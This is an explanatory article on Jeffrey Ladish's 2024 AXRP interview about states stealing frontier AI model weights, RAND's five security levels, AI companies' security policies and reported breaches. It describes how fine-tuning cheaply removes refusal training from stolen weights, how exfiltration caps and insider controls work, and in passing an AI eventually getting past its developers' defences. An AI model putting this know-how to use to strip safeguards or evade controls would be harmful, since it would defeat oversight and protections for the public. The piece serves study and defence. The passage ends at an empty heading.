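# Jeffrey Ladish's 2024 AXRP interview on state theft of AI model weights, and what followed

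## The interview, model weights and RAND's five security levels

*AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, episode 30 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, came out on 30 April 2024. Filan interviews researchers on the podcast about the dangers of advanced AI and ways to reduce them. Ladish directed Palisade Research, which studies how well AI systems can hack and deceive people. He had earlier helped build the information security team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

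Much of the interview covers other topics, including phishing emails written by language models, an AI system that hired an odd-job worker to deliver balloons, and when governments should step in. Partway through, Filan turns to whether AI companies can keep their most capable systems, known as frontier models, from being stolen. Ladish thought they could not protect them from a determined state. He was worried because of what a thief would have after the theft, and he measured the companies against a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute.

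### What a thief would hold

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights, and afterwards they hold what the model has learned. RAND's 2024 newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* describes them as "numeric variables that encode the core intelligence of an AI". Most of what a developer spends on data, chips and engineering goes into producing that file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

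A thief who copies the file avoids those costs but still needs the model's architecture, which is the layout of the calculation that the numbers fit into, and computing power to run the model. The structure of the file may reveal the architecture. In 2024, RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words of text.

Ladish contrasted stolen model weights with stolen plans for the American F-35 fighter jet. He told Filan that Chinese hackers took the plans and learned a good deal by reverse-engineering them, but could not feed them to a 3D printer and get a plane. Building one takes factories and know-how that nobody writes down, whereas a thief can simply run a stolen model. Filan suggested stolen credit card numbers as a closer match, since a thief can spend with them straight away, but noted that the cards work only for a limited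 time.

Once someone has copied a model's weights, nobody can revoke the copy. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model in 2023, and Ladish recalled that within a couple of weeks someone had posted them for anyone to download. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The F-35 comparison is a little overstated. Running a frontier model for many users takes a lot of chips, so a state or a large firm gains far more from stolen weights than a lone hacker does. The weights also don't contain instructions for building the next model. Ladish granted this, saying that a rival with GPT-4's weights could quickly launch a competing product, but would also want the source code and the engineers to train a successor. He thought the source code was probably more dangerous to lose than the weights.

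RAND's 2024 scale does not cover code and methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) gives them a separate scale and explains that such know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so it generally cannot be isolated as a single digital object. Weights are a single object, which makes them attractive to steal but also gives a security team something definite to guard.

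### Why safeguards do not survive a theft

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. The filters are separate software, so a thief who runs the model on other machines can leave them out. The refusals are part of the weights, but Ladish's own research had already shown that someone who has the weights can remove them.

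In 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of models with freely downloadable weights, after putting a great deal of work into its safety training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used fine-tuning, a short round of further training, to undo that safety training in all three sizes of the model (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) on a budget of less than $200. The largest version refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 5 afterwards. Its score on a broad test of knowledge went from 0.62 to 0.63, so by that measure it had lost no general ability.

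*BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper from Palisade, reported the same outcome for the 13-billion-weight version, again for under $200. By July 2024 the price had fallen to less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's next generation of models, according to a follow-up paper, *Badllama 3* (2024).

Ladish guessed that months of careful work can be undone so cheaply because safety training does not erase any of the knowledge, including harmful knowledge, that a model picks up in the first long stage of training. It only teaches the model to hold back in certain circumstances, and a little more training reverses that. Filan asked why, if refusal is such a thin layer, it is hard to add in the first place. Ladish answered that it is perhaps "shallow over a pretty large surface area", which would also explain why users keep finding odd phrasings and languages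 in which a model fails to refuse. He said he did not understand the mechanism.

Filan also raised the standard objection to this kind of research, that much of what an unguarded model will tell you can be found with a web search. Ladish agreed that a search engine was the right comparison, and said that the altered Llama 2 would answer anything but was "just not that smart". His experiments therefore show that the guardrails can be removed, but not that a 2023 model without them was dangerous.

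He was worried about later models, as were RAND's researchers. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first-named author, told VentureBeat in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he was more concerned about models' future capabilities than their current ones, and that models might plausibly matter to national security within two years. The search-engine objection weakens as models get better at tasks that a web page can't do for you.

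A thief would also have a reason to strip the safeguards. Ladish imagined a competitor that has fallen behind and steals a frontier model. He expected safeguards to reduce performance somewhat, so removing them would be a quick way to catch up. He called this scenario very specific. He also doubted that fine-tuning would ever make a highly capable system safe, in which case the thief would have fewer working safeguards to remove.

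The finding about refusals has held up. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, meaning models with published weights, including five variants that researchers had hardened against tampering. Safety training did not survive tampering in any of them, while general ability largely did. The models were small, with at most about 8 billion weights, and a frontier model could in principle behave differently. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, no one has demonstrated tamper-resistant safeguards at frontier scale.

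A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less to recover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as methods applied after training did. But filtering does not deal with abilities that have both good and bad uses, as Lermen and colleagues had already pointed out in 2023. For example, a model that writes software well can also do much of what hacking requires.

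### RAND's scale

If the safeguards are lost once the weights are stolen, protection has to come before the theft. Filan brought up RAND's work because Ladish had given a talk on roughly this subject at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. RAND issued an interim report in 2023 and announced the final one on 30 May 2024, a month after the episode.

The final report is based mainly on interviews with experts. RAND's account of the method lists 32 of them (the conclusion gives 31), including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. Others came from the security industry and from national security posts in government. With their help, the researchers sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, from amateurs to the most capable states. They then listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, in nine groups. These include unpatched software, cracked passwords, bribery, job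 applicants planted by a rival, and armed break-ins.

Before including a method, the researchers looked for evidence that someone had used it in the real world. Where they found none, they relied on experts who had seen it used or judged it likely. With the experts' help, they then estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each category of attacker. They rated eight of the 38 methods as likely infeasible for all but the top two categories.

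Each security level is meant to defend against one category of attacker. The protections below are examples from much longer lists, and each level also includes the requirements of the levels under it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | Storage of weights on servers only; outside security reviews |
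| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access to the weights; software that lets staff use a model without copying it |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption of the weights even while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection; eight independent layers of security |

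The first two levels are ordinary good practice, done thoroughly. At SL3, RAND tells defenders to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected advantage: a job at the company, a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it), or better knowledge of the system than its builders have. Fewer people may access the weights, and a second, independent layer of security must back up the first.

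At SL4, defenders can no longer rely on software assurances at the critical points and must build the limits into hardware. The size of the file helps them, because frontier models run to terabytes and a cable physically capped at one megabyte per second would need more than eleven days to carry a single terabyte. The experts disagreed about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought them ineffective and crippling.

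When RAND published the scale, it wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and added that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Part of the difficulty is commercial, because customers expect to reach a model over the internet at any hour, but the surest protection is to disconnect it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for a purpose-built facility to get round this, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

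Each security level is defined by the attacker it should stop, and the listed protections are RAND's estimate of the minimum needed to stop that attacker. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. A company could therefore implement every protection listed under SL4 and still not know whether they would stop an SL4 attacker. RAND says the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

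Ladish was speaking from RAND's interim report, and his summary is looser than the final wording. He described SL2 as protection against "some opportunistic threats", while in the final report it covers most professional opportunistic threats. He said SL4 protects against most state actors, or most of their attacks, but not against the top states when they make the target a priority. That is close, but the final report draws the line by type of operation. SL4 covers attacks by even the most capable countries if they can run that type of attack more than a hundred times a year.

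Ladish described SL5 more strictly than RAND does. He described it as defending against the top states even when they prioritise you, while RAND requires only that an organisation could "plausibly" claim to stop most such operations.

Ladish's description differs most from the final report at SL3. For that level he spoke of most non-state attackers, giving ransomware gangs, blackmailers and criminal groups as examples. He did not mention employees there, though he discussed insider threats later in the interview. The final report includes insiders in its definition of SL3 but not SL2, and lists them among the biggest risks remaining at SL2. A company that could hold off a ransomware gang but not one of its own disgruntled engineers might therefore meet Ladish's description of SL3, but would still be at SL2 under RAND's definition.

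## Why Ladish thought AI companies could not stop a determined state

In April 2024 Ladish put the leading AI companies between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale. At that level they could probably stop most opportunistic attackers and many criminal groups, but he expected the most capable states to target them. He called the situation "pretty dire". He had made the same argument that February at EA Global, in a talk he posted in July as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

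Ladish argued that the best state hackers can break into almost any target they make a priority, and that AI companies either are such a target or soon will be. He thought the companies' defences were far too weak to stop these hackers. In his view, stronger defences would slow research and put off staff, and a company has too little reason to accept those drawbacks because it can survive the theft of a model.

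### What the best hackers can do

Ladish granted that ordinary computer security had improved greatly. He asked his EA Global audience who had noticed malware or a similar problem in the past year, and very few hands went up. He thought half the audience would have raised their hands in 2000. But the best attackers had kept pace. He told Filan that the top states can hack almost anything if they spend enough. A zero-day in Google's Chrome browser might cost a million dollars to develop, and every use carries a risk that Google will notice and fix the flaw. States therefore choose their targets, and most people are safe because hacking them isn't worth the money.

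In the talk, Ladish gave examples of targets that hackers had breached. Chinese hackers reached the F-35 plans by breaking into the less secure of the many companies working on the jet, then moving on to others. Chinese state hackers also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including the forms on which applicants for security clearance list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. The CIA kept its staff records in a separate database, but that gave some officers away, because a diplomat who should have had a clearance but was missing from the stolen records was probably a CIA officer.

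These cases are all successes, and nobody has a matching list of failures, so they can't show how often a priority attack works. "Almost any target" is Ladish's judgement, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about it.

States also have ways of collecting zero-days that other attackers lack. Sella Nevo of RAND described one on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). China requires any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report the software flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hacking units.

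A group much weaker than a state had already done a lot of damage. In 2022 a gang called Lapsus$ broke into the chipmaker Nvidia and stole 71,000 employee usernames and passwords, along with source code and information about its graphics chips. The gang also took source code from Microsoft and hacked Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. Ladish said it was only a slight exaggeration to call them a group of teenagers. They got in by tricking people, without zero-days or advanced tools.

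Ladish called his rating of the AI companies an informed guess, based on conversations with people in the field. He knew Anthropic best. Its security team had once been just him and one colleague, both part time, but by 2024 it had about 30 people. He expected the company to reach SL3 that year, which he called amazing. He insisted that the companies were not lazy. SL5 is so hard to reach that he couldn't name any organisation, including intelligence agencies, that had clearly done it.

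Nevo was harsher about the tools that AI companies build on. He said the rush to market had left the field with software less secure than ordinary software, and some widely used packages are not meant for secure environments, according to their own documentation.

### Why companies would not close the gap alone

Every program and connection gives an attacker another way in, so defending against a top state means doing without most of them. Ladish thought he and a small team could build a messaging device that would withstand state hackers, at least until one had physical access to it. It would send only plain text, with no PDFs or emojis, and would not be much fun to use.

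An AI company would have to accept similar limits on most of its work. Ladish recalled a joke by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a future data centre would sit next to a nuclear power plant and a bunker. He thought the bunker was sensible, since some attackers are willing to send spies. But top researchers, who can earn millions of dollars a year and choose their employer, probably don't want to move to the desert to work in a secure facility. He guessed, without much confidence, that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget.

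He doubted that companies would pay that. Most startups neglect security, and he thought they were right to, because they are far more likely to fail from a lack of customers than from a hack. He saw something similar at the big AI companies. OpenAI had once exposed the titles of some users' chats to other users, which was embarrassing but did not hurt its profits. He thought OpenAI would survive even the theft of GPT-4's weights, because it would still have the engineers to train the next model. As evidence, he noted that its rivals had taken a long time to match GPT-4, even though they seemed to have the computing power. Filan added that OpenAI would probably lose no revenue if North Korea got the weights, since it had no customers there.

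The rest of the harm would fall on everyone else. A company that spent a third of its budget on security would also fall behind competitors that didn't. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay on the security of American AI companies, made the related complaint that these companies measured themselves against "random tech startups". Ladish thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and a few to SL4, but not to SL5. His reasoning assumes that a theft will continue to cost the company little, which a government could change, for instance by fining companies that lose their weights.

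### What SL5 would take

Despite all this, Ladish called securing the weights one of the most tractable problems in AI safety. Security engineers already know how to protect complicated systems, whereas nobody knows whether advanced AI can be made to want the right things. Filan asked how much of the gap companies could close with existing methods. Ladish's "pretty wild guess" was that security staff at an ordinary company could supply 20% of what was needed and Google's best people perhaps 70%, which left 30% for new research. Google was ahead, he said, because it had spent years thinking about state attackers. Part of the new research would be adapting the security chips in modern phones, which protect secrets even when the rest of the phone is compromised, to guard model weights.

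RAND's researchers had suggested that the work needed for SL5 might take as long as five years. Ladish said he didn't know enough to judge that figure and hoped someone would prove it wrong. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that wanted to give American AI labs the option of SL5 within three years. Since that plan started later, both timetables point to about 2028 or 2029.

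Ladish thought companies were very unlikely to reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. A government can make every company bear the cost, so that none is at a disadvantage for being careful. It can also screen staff in ways that employment law doesn't allow companies to, and put armed guards on the data centres.

It also employs the best attackers, and Ladish thought a company needed them to find out whether its defences worked. Companies usually hire testers to try to break in, but those testers can't legally plant a spy, threaten an employee or tamper with a supplier's software.

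But he did not want to hand the whole job to the government. Hackers had got into the NSA and the FBI too, and the best defenders work at technology companies, for salaries the state can't match. He also worried about any government having exclusive control of such a powerful technology. He favoured some kind of partnership, perhaps with partial nationalisation, but admitted he had no clear plan for it.

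### Source code, weights and the size of the file

Ladish ranked source code above weights because he most feared that someone would build an even more powerful system. He imagined a careful company that has a very capable model and waits to build the next one until it knows how to make it safe. A thief with the code and the training methods could build that next model without waiting.

Code is also harder to guard, because many engineers have to read and edit it, while few people need direct access to the weights. Nevo gave the example of a chief executive who is 98% sure that each of 50 employees with access to the weights won't leak them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With 200 people, a plausible number for a code base, it drops below 2%. The calculation assumes that each employee's behavior is independent of the others', which is too simple, but the risk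 does climb quickly as more people get access.

Filan replied that a thief with only the source code would still need a great deal of computing power to train a model, whereas stolen weights are already trained. Ladish didn't respond to this in the interview. The objection is strongest when the thief is short of chips. A state with large data centres could use the code, and Ladish's ranking seems right for that state if the concern is a more powerful successor. The weights matter more for immediate misuse.

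The size of the weights allows a defence that doesn't work for code. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post Ladish recommended to Filan, Greenblatt proposed capping the total data that can leave the servers running a model. The answers sent to users are tiny compared with the weights, so a company could set the cap high enough to serve its customers but too low for the weights to get out, even if an attacker had complete control of the servers.

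Ladish liked a physical limit on the cable's data rate because it depends on fewer assumptions about the software, but he wanted other layers of defence as well. At RAND's example cap of one megabyte per second, copying out the weights would take days, but copying out a 100-megabyte code base would take less than two minutes. Two years later, Rinberg and four co-authors returned to Greenblatt's idea in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. Compressing legitimate answers allows the cap to be tighter.

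### Knowing whether anyone got in

Ladish's notes for the interview contained only two words, "security epistemology", by which he meant the problem of knowing how secure you are when the best attackers leave no visible trace. An engineer who keeps a website running can see how often it goes down, but Ladish had no comparable way to tell whether the protections he kept adding at Anthropic worked.

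Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they lock a victim's files and demand money, and Ladish felt he had a good idea of what they could do. But state spies want to stay hidden. He said that leaked lists of NSA targets include many organisations that didn't disclose a break-in at the time, and that many of them hadn't known about it. So a company with no known break-ins may not have been attacked, may have stopped the attackers, or may have missed them.

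The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, shows how long a skilled intruder can go unnoticed. As Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, hackers thought to work for Russian intelligence hid a back door in software updates that 18,000 organisations downloaded. They used it to plant spying software in more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and were inside for about 14 months before anyone noticed.

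The Washington Times (2024) reported a story from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that had looked into security at AI labs. Harris said a security official at one lab had told a colleague that the lab was not concerned about Chinese theft. The reason, according to Tech Newsday's *Top AI Labs Have Minimal Defense Against Espionage, Researchers Say*, was that no similar model had appeared in China. The story had passed through several people before Harris told it, so it is weak evidence about the lab. But the reasoning is bad either way, because a state that stole a model for its own intelligence work would have no reason to release it.

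The same problem weakens Ladish's own claims. He had a two-page list of targets that Chinese state hackers were publicly known to have compromised in 2023, but he wanted to know far more. He told Filan that both he and RAND might be wrong. His view that many thefts go unseen is also very hard to refute, because years without a reported theft would be consistent with it.

### Would a state want the weights?

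A state will make an AI company a priority target only if it has a good use for what it steals. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives several reasons to doubt that it would. A country such as Russia lacks the chips to sell access to a stolen model at a competitive price, and the original developer could respond by releasing a better one. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the stolen model soon loses much of its value. Ladish, by contrast, thought a copy of GPT-4 run from China or Russia would be quite valuable.

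Some uses of a stolen model don't depend on customers. Banerjee points out that a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development, which might involve few users and therefore far fewer chips. When Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model would lose its value once a better one came out, he answered that it might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. He added that age hardly matters for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one is released.

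Neither answer fully deals with open-weight models. If a free model with the same dangerous ability is going to arrive within months, a patient attacker can wait and download it. The motive to steal is strongest for models that a company has not released. Banerjee imagines one, used only inside the company, that makes AI research five times as fast. A state that stole it could speed up its own research by as much. Research on that scale takes a lot of chips, so this use suits a state that already has a serious AI programme. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* also singles out unreleased models, and lists sabotage alongside theft among China's motives.

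### What he expected

Ladish gave no probability that a state would steal a model's weights, and no date by which one would. His more specific expectations can be checked, at least in part:

- The leading AI companies stood between SL2 and SL3 in early 2024.
- Anthropic would reach SL3 during 2024.
- SL5 was far off, and companies would not get there without heavy government involvement.
- The most capable states were already targeting AI companies, or would be.
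- Successful thefts would often go unseen. In the talk he said of states stealing weights and other key secrets, "I expect it has already happened".
- Attackers would use AI more and more for hacking, which is all knowledge and computer work, with cheap experiments and fast feedback.

In a 2025 interview republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*, Ladish still placed most AI companies between SL2 and SL3. He said some might have reached SL3, but that this was not obvious to him, which is more hesitant than his 2024 forecast for Anthropic. He also stressed that security is only a temporary protection, because companies that keep building more capable systems will eventually build one that can get past their defences. In 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, he said that AI hacking ability had arrived sooner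 than he expected, and that companies still avoided cutting their machines off completely because it was "annoying and expensive".

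## What companies promised and how secure they became

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies that call for stronger protection as a model's dangerous abilities grow. None of the companies promises to stop every attacker. Anthropic has described its protections in the most detail, and it is the company Ladish predicted would reach SL3 during 2024.

### The case for raising security in steps

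Guarding a model as tightly as an intelligence agency guards its secrets is expensive and slows research. If the model can do little harm, these precautions achieve almost nothing. If only one company takes them, a thief can steal a similar model from a rival, and the careful company falls behind, leaving the most capable models with the developers that protect them least. On this view, it makes sense to wait until a model is dangerous enough to justify the expense and delay, and to press for rules that bind everyone.

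Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, applies similar reasoning to risk in general. For each danger, the company estimates both the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company with imperfect security may add little risk if its rivals hold similar, less protected models, even if the industry as a whole creates a large risk. Google DeepMind made this point about security in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It addressed its recommendations to the whole field because strong security at one developer does much less good if the others don't follow.

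War on the Rocks (2025) argued that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while the leading models improve in months. A company that waits to start this work until a model crosses a danger threshold will therefore be late, unless it sets the threshold well below the point where the model becomes worth a state's effort to steal.

The argument about rivals also assumes that they have comparable models to steal, which is less true of models a company keeps to itself. The commentator Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, disclosed an internal-only model that was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", the strongest model it then offered to customers. If no rival has a model that good, a thief who wants one has to get it from Anthropic.

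A shared standard would remove much of the disadvantage of acting alone, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, could draft one. *The AI Security Landscape*, its executive director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee, describes the forum as an industry-supported non-profit that works with six member firms on large-scale risks.

### What triggers stronger security

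The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI improving itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs stronger safeguards before release, including security controls. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. The framework describes the security controls in general terms and does not tie them to a RAND level.

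Google DeepMind's framework names RAND levels. It recommends roughly SL2, which RAND designed to stop professional hackers making a moderate effort, for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and reserves SL4, which is meant to stop most state operations, for models that could fully automate that research.

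Anthropic uses its own tiers, set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It first applied the third, the ASL-3 security standard, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the standard. By February 2026 its two strongest models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, were under ASL-3, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 stayed at ASL-2.

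### Whom Anthropic's standard leaves out

The names ASL-3 and SL3 look alike, but the two standards cover different attackers. In February 2026 Anthropic described ASL-3 models as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and then listed the exceptions:

- "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", for example through new attack methods or by compromising an insider;
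- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, which can build new attacks out of zero-days;
- "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as insiders with standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

That wording covers a broad state hacking campaign that happens to hit Anthropic along with many other companies, but not a state operation aimed at Anthropic, which is the kind Ladish was worried about.

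The exception for insiders matters most for his forecast, because SL3 covers insiders. Under ASL-3, a disgruntled engineer who works on the servers that run Claude counts as sophisticated, and so falls under the exception, because the job gives them access, even if their skills are ordinary. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Anthropic had widened this exception about a week before it first applied the standard.

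### The controls it described

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it had more than 100 security controls. It described ten of them in February 2026, and several match ideas from RAND and defences Ladish discussed. Staff need a second employee's approval to access the weights. Only approved software runs on their devices, and people with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if a thief has stolen valid login details.

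The second approval should help a good deal against a single corrupt employee. In Nevo's example of 50 people with access, there is about a 64% chance that at least one would leak, but only about a 26% chance that at least two would, and those two would still have to find each other. But the calculation leaves out the chance that one person tricks a colleague into approving a request.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which makes copying several terabytes of weights slower and easier to notice. It uses network restrictions rather than the physical cap on the cable that Ladish preferred. Anthropic gave no figure for its limit, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

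This programme is much more than most companies have, but it is hard to assess from outside. Anthropic blacked out part of its description of the second-approval rule and one whole appendix for public safety reasons. That is reasonable, since a list of weak points would help an attacker, but it leaves the public knowing roughly what the controls are and very little about how well they work.

Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy listed required controls as well as general aims. Version 3, which took effect in early 2026, dropped these lists because Anthropic said it had found them "overly rigid". A fixed list can go out of date or push a security team into work that doesn't reduce the risk, but outsiders can check for a specific control more easily than they can judge whether a company is "highly protected".

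Such policies were meant to commit a company in advance to a set response if a model crossed a set threshold. After seeing how companies revise these policies, Zvi now expects them to move the threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions when a model is plainly risky but hasn't crossed it. Zvi thought Anthropic and OpenAI had made what seemed like good decisions about which models to release and when. But if companies can move the thresholds, outsiders have to rely on their judgement about weight security.

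### The dispute over the cloud companies

Critics have argued that Anthropic probably does not meet even its own standard. It says it protects ASL-3 models against corporate espionage, but it also offers them through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google is one of its main rivals, and some people at these companies may be able to reach the machines that hold the weights.

Anthropic's answer is that such people count as sophisticated insiders, so the standard does not cover them. The critics found this hard to reconcile with the policy's wording. By their estimate, it leaves hundreds of people with both the opportunity and a motive to gain access to the weights, including some who work for companies whose interests conflict with Anthropic's. They also argued that permission to work with the weights is not the same as permission to do so without extensive logging, so someone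 with legitimate access who worked without that logging would still be committing a breach.

Anthropic's reading is consistent with its definition, which depends on access and does not mention who employs the insider. But the reading greatly weakens the promise on corporate espionage, because it leaves out some of the people best placed to spy for a competitor. This is true even if none of them has tried to take the weights.

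### What Anthropic conceded in August 2026

The August report kept the same exclusions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet defend against sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of zero-days. The commentary counts ten controls, as in February, and notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six.

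Anthropic also gave three reasons why protection would get harder. First, it keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with less mature security than others, and each addition gives attackers more places to try. Second, AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps capable attackers. Third, Anthropic has been making it harder to exploit its models in other ways, for instance by checking customers' identities more strictly and by hindering distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). As those routes get harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

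In 2024 Ladish had described the gap mainly as the amount of security companies would have to add. Anthropic's account suggests that a company also becomes less safe over time if it keeps its security at the same level.

The report received little outside review. Zvi pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have asked for an external review but had not.

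### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. Faisal (2026) relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies "at or just below" level 3 on RAND's scale. Some retellings shortened this to "below". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

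Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has looked into how both companies protect their systems, was firmer than the two unnamed people, telling the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on security. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her as saying that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

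Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is fair, because an outside reviewer can miss controls the company has never described, but also weaknesses, so the true rating could be higher or lower. The complaint does little to answer Rosen, however, because Anthropic's published standard already leaves out some of the insiders that SL3 is meant to stop.

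People familiar with the companies contributed to the scale. RAND thanked Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, for his contribution to the report that set out the levels, and also thanked Neuberger. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gave a separate, slightly more generous estimate that frontier companies' security was "broadly equivalent" to SL3. The published estimates are therefore close, but nobody has published the evidence behind them, and experts could reasonably disagree by half a level or more.

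Rosen's list of what the companies would need to do is similar to Ladish's from 2024. She told the newspaper that they should isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can access. Mehta adds that these measures could slow the development of new models. Like Ladish, Rosen wanted the government involved, and suggested that it share classified threat assessments and expertise.

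Part of that arrangement already exists on a small scale. Anthropic supplies versions of Claude for national security work through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance and works on an accredited network. So a company can run a recent model in a closed facility for a limited group of users. These restrictions do little to prevent theft, though, because the strongest of these versions was built on Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold commercially, so a spy could go after a copy outside the classified cloud.

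The companies have also started hiring people who know how states operate. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had hired from the CIA.

### What the law requires

Neuberger wanted companies to be required to do more because the existing rules let them make most of the choices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection and does not require protection against states. A company that openly excludes state attackers, as Anthropic does, can still comply.

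The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. A voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, explains how to comply. Signatories must specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, including outside non-state groups, insiders and any "other expected threat actors". The code does not name states or require a particular RAND security level, though a company that expects states to attack it should arguably list them.

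The two sets of rules differ more on what a company must report after a theft. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so if a spy agency copied a model and used it without causing either, the company would not have to tell the state. Signatories to the European code must report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of discovering it, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

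## Reported breaches, espionage and copying since 2024

As of early December 2026, no government or AI company had publicly confirmed or officially alleged that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. Several other thefts and break-ins have become public, and so has a great deal of copying by Chinese companies that did not involve the weights.

| Case | Who did it | What they got | State involved? | Weights taken? |
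|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | An unnamed hacker | Details of how OpenAI designs its technology | No known link | None reported |
| Google, 2022–23 | Linwei Ding, an engineer there | Files on AI chips and training systems | Prosecutors failed to prove it | None reported |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 2026 | Contractors at outside vendors | Unauthorised use of the model | None reported | No |
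| OpenAI, 2026 | Hacktron, a small security firm | Access to an internal code repository | No | None reported |
| Copying of American models, since late 2024 | Six Chinese AI companies, according to US agencies | Billions of tokens of the models' answers | Government "likely" aware | No, answers only |

### Break-ins and insiders

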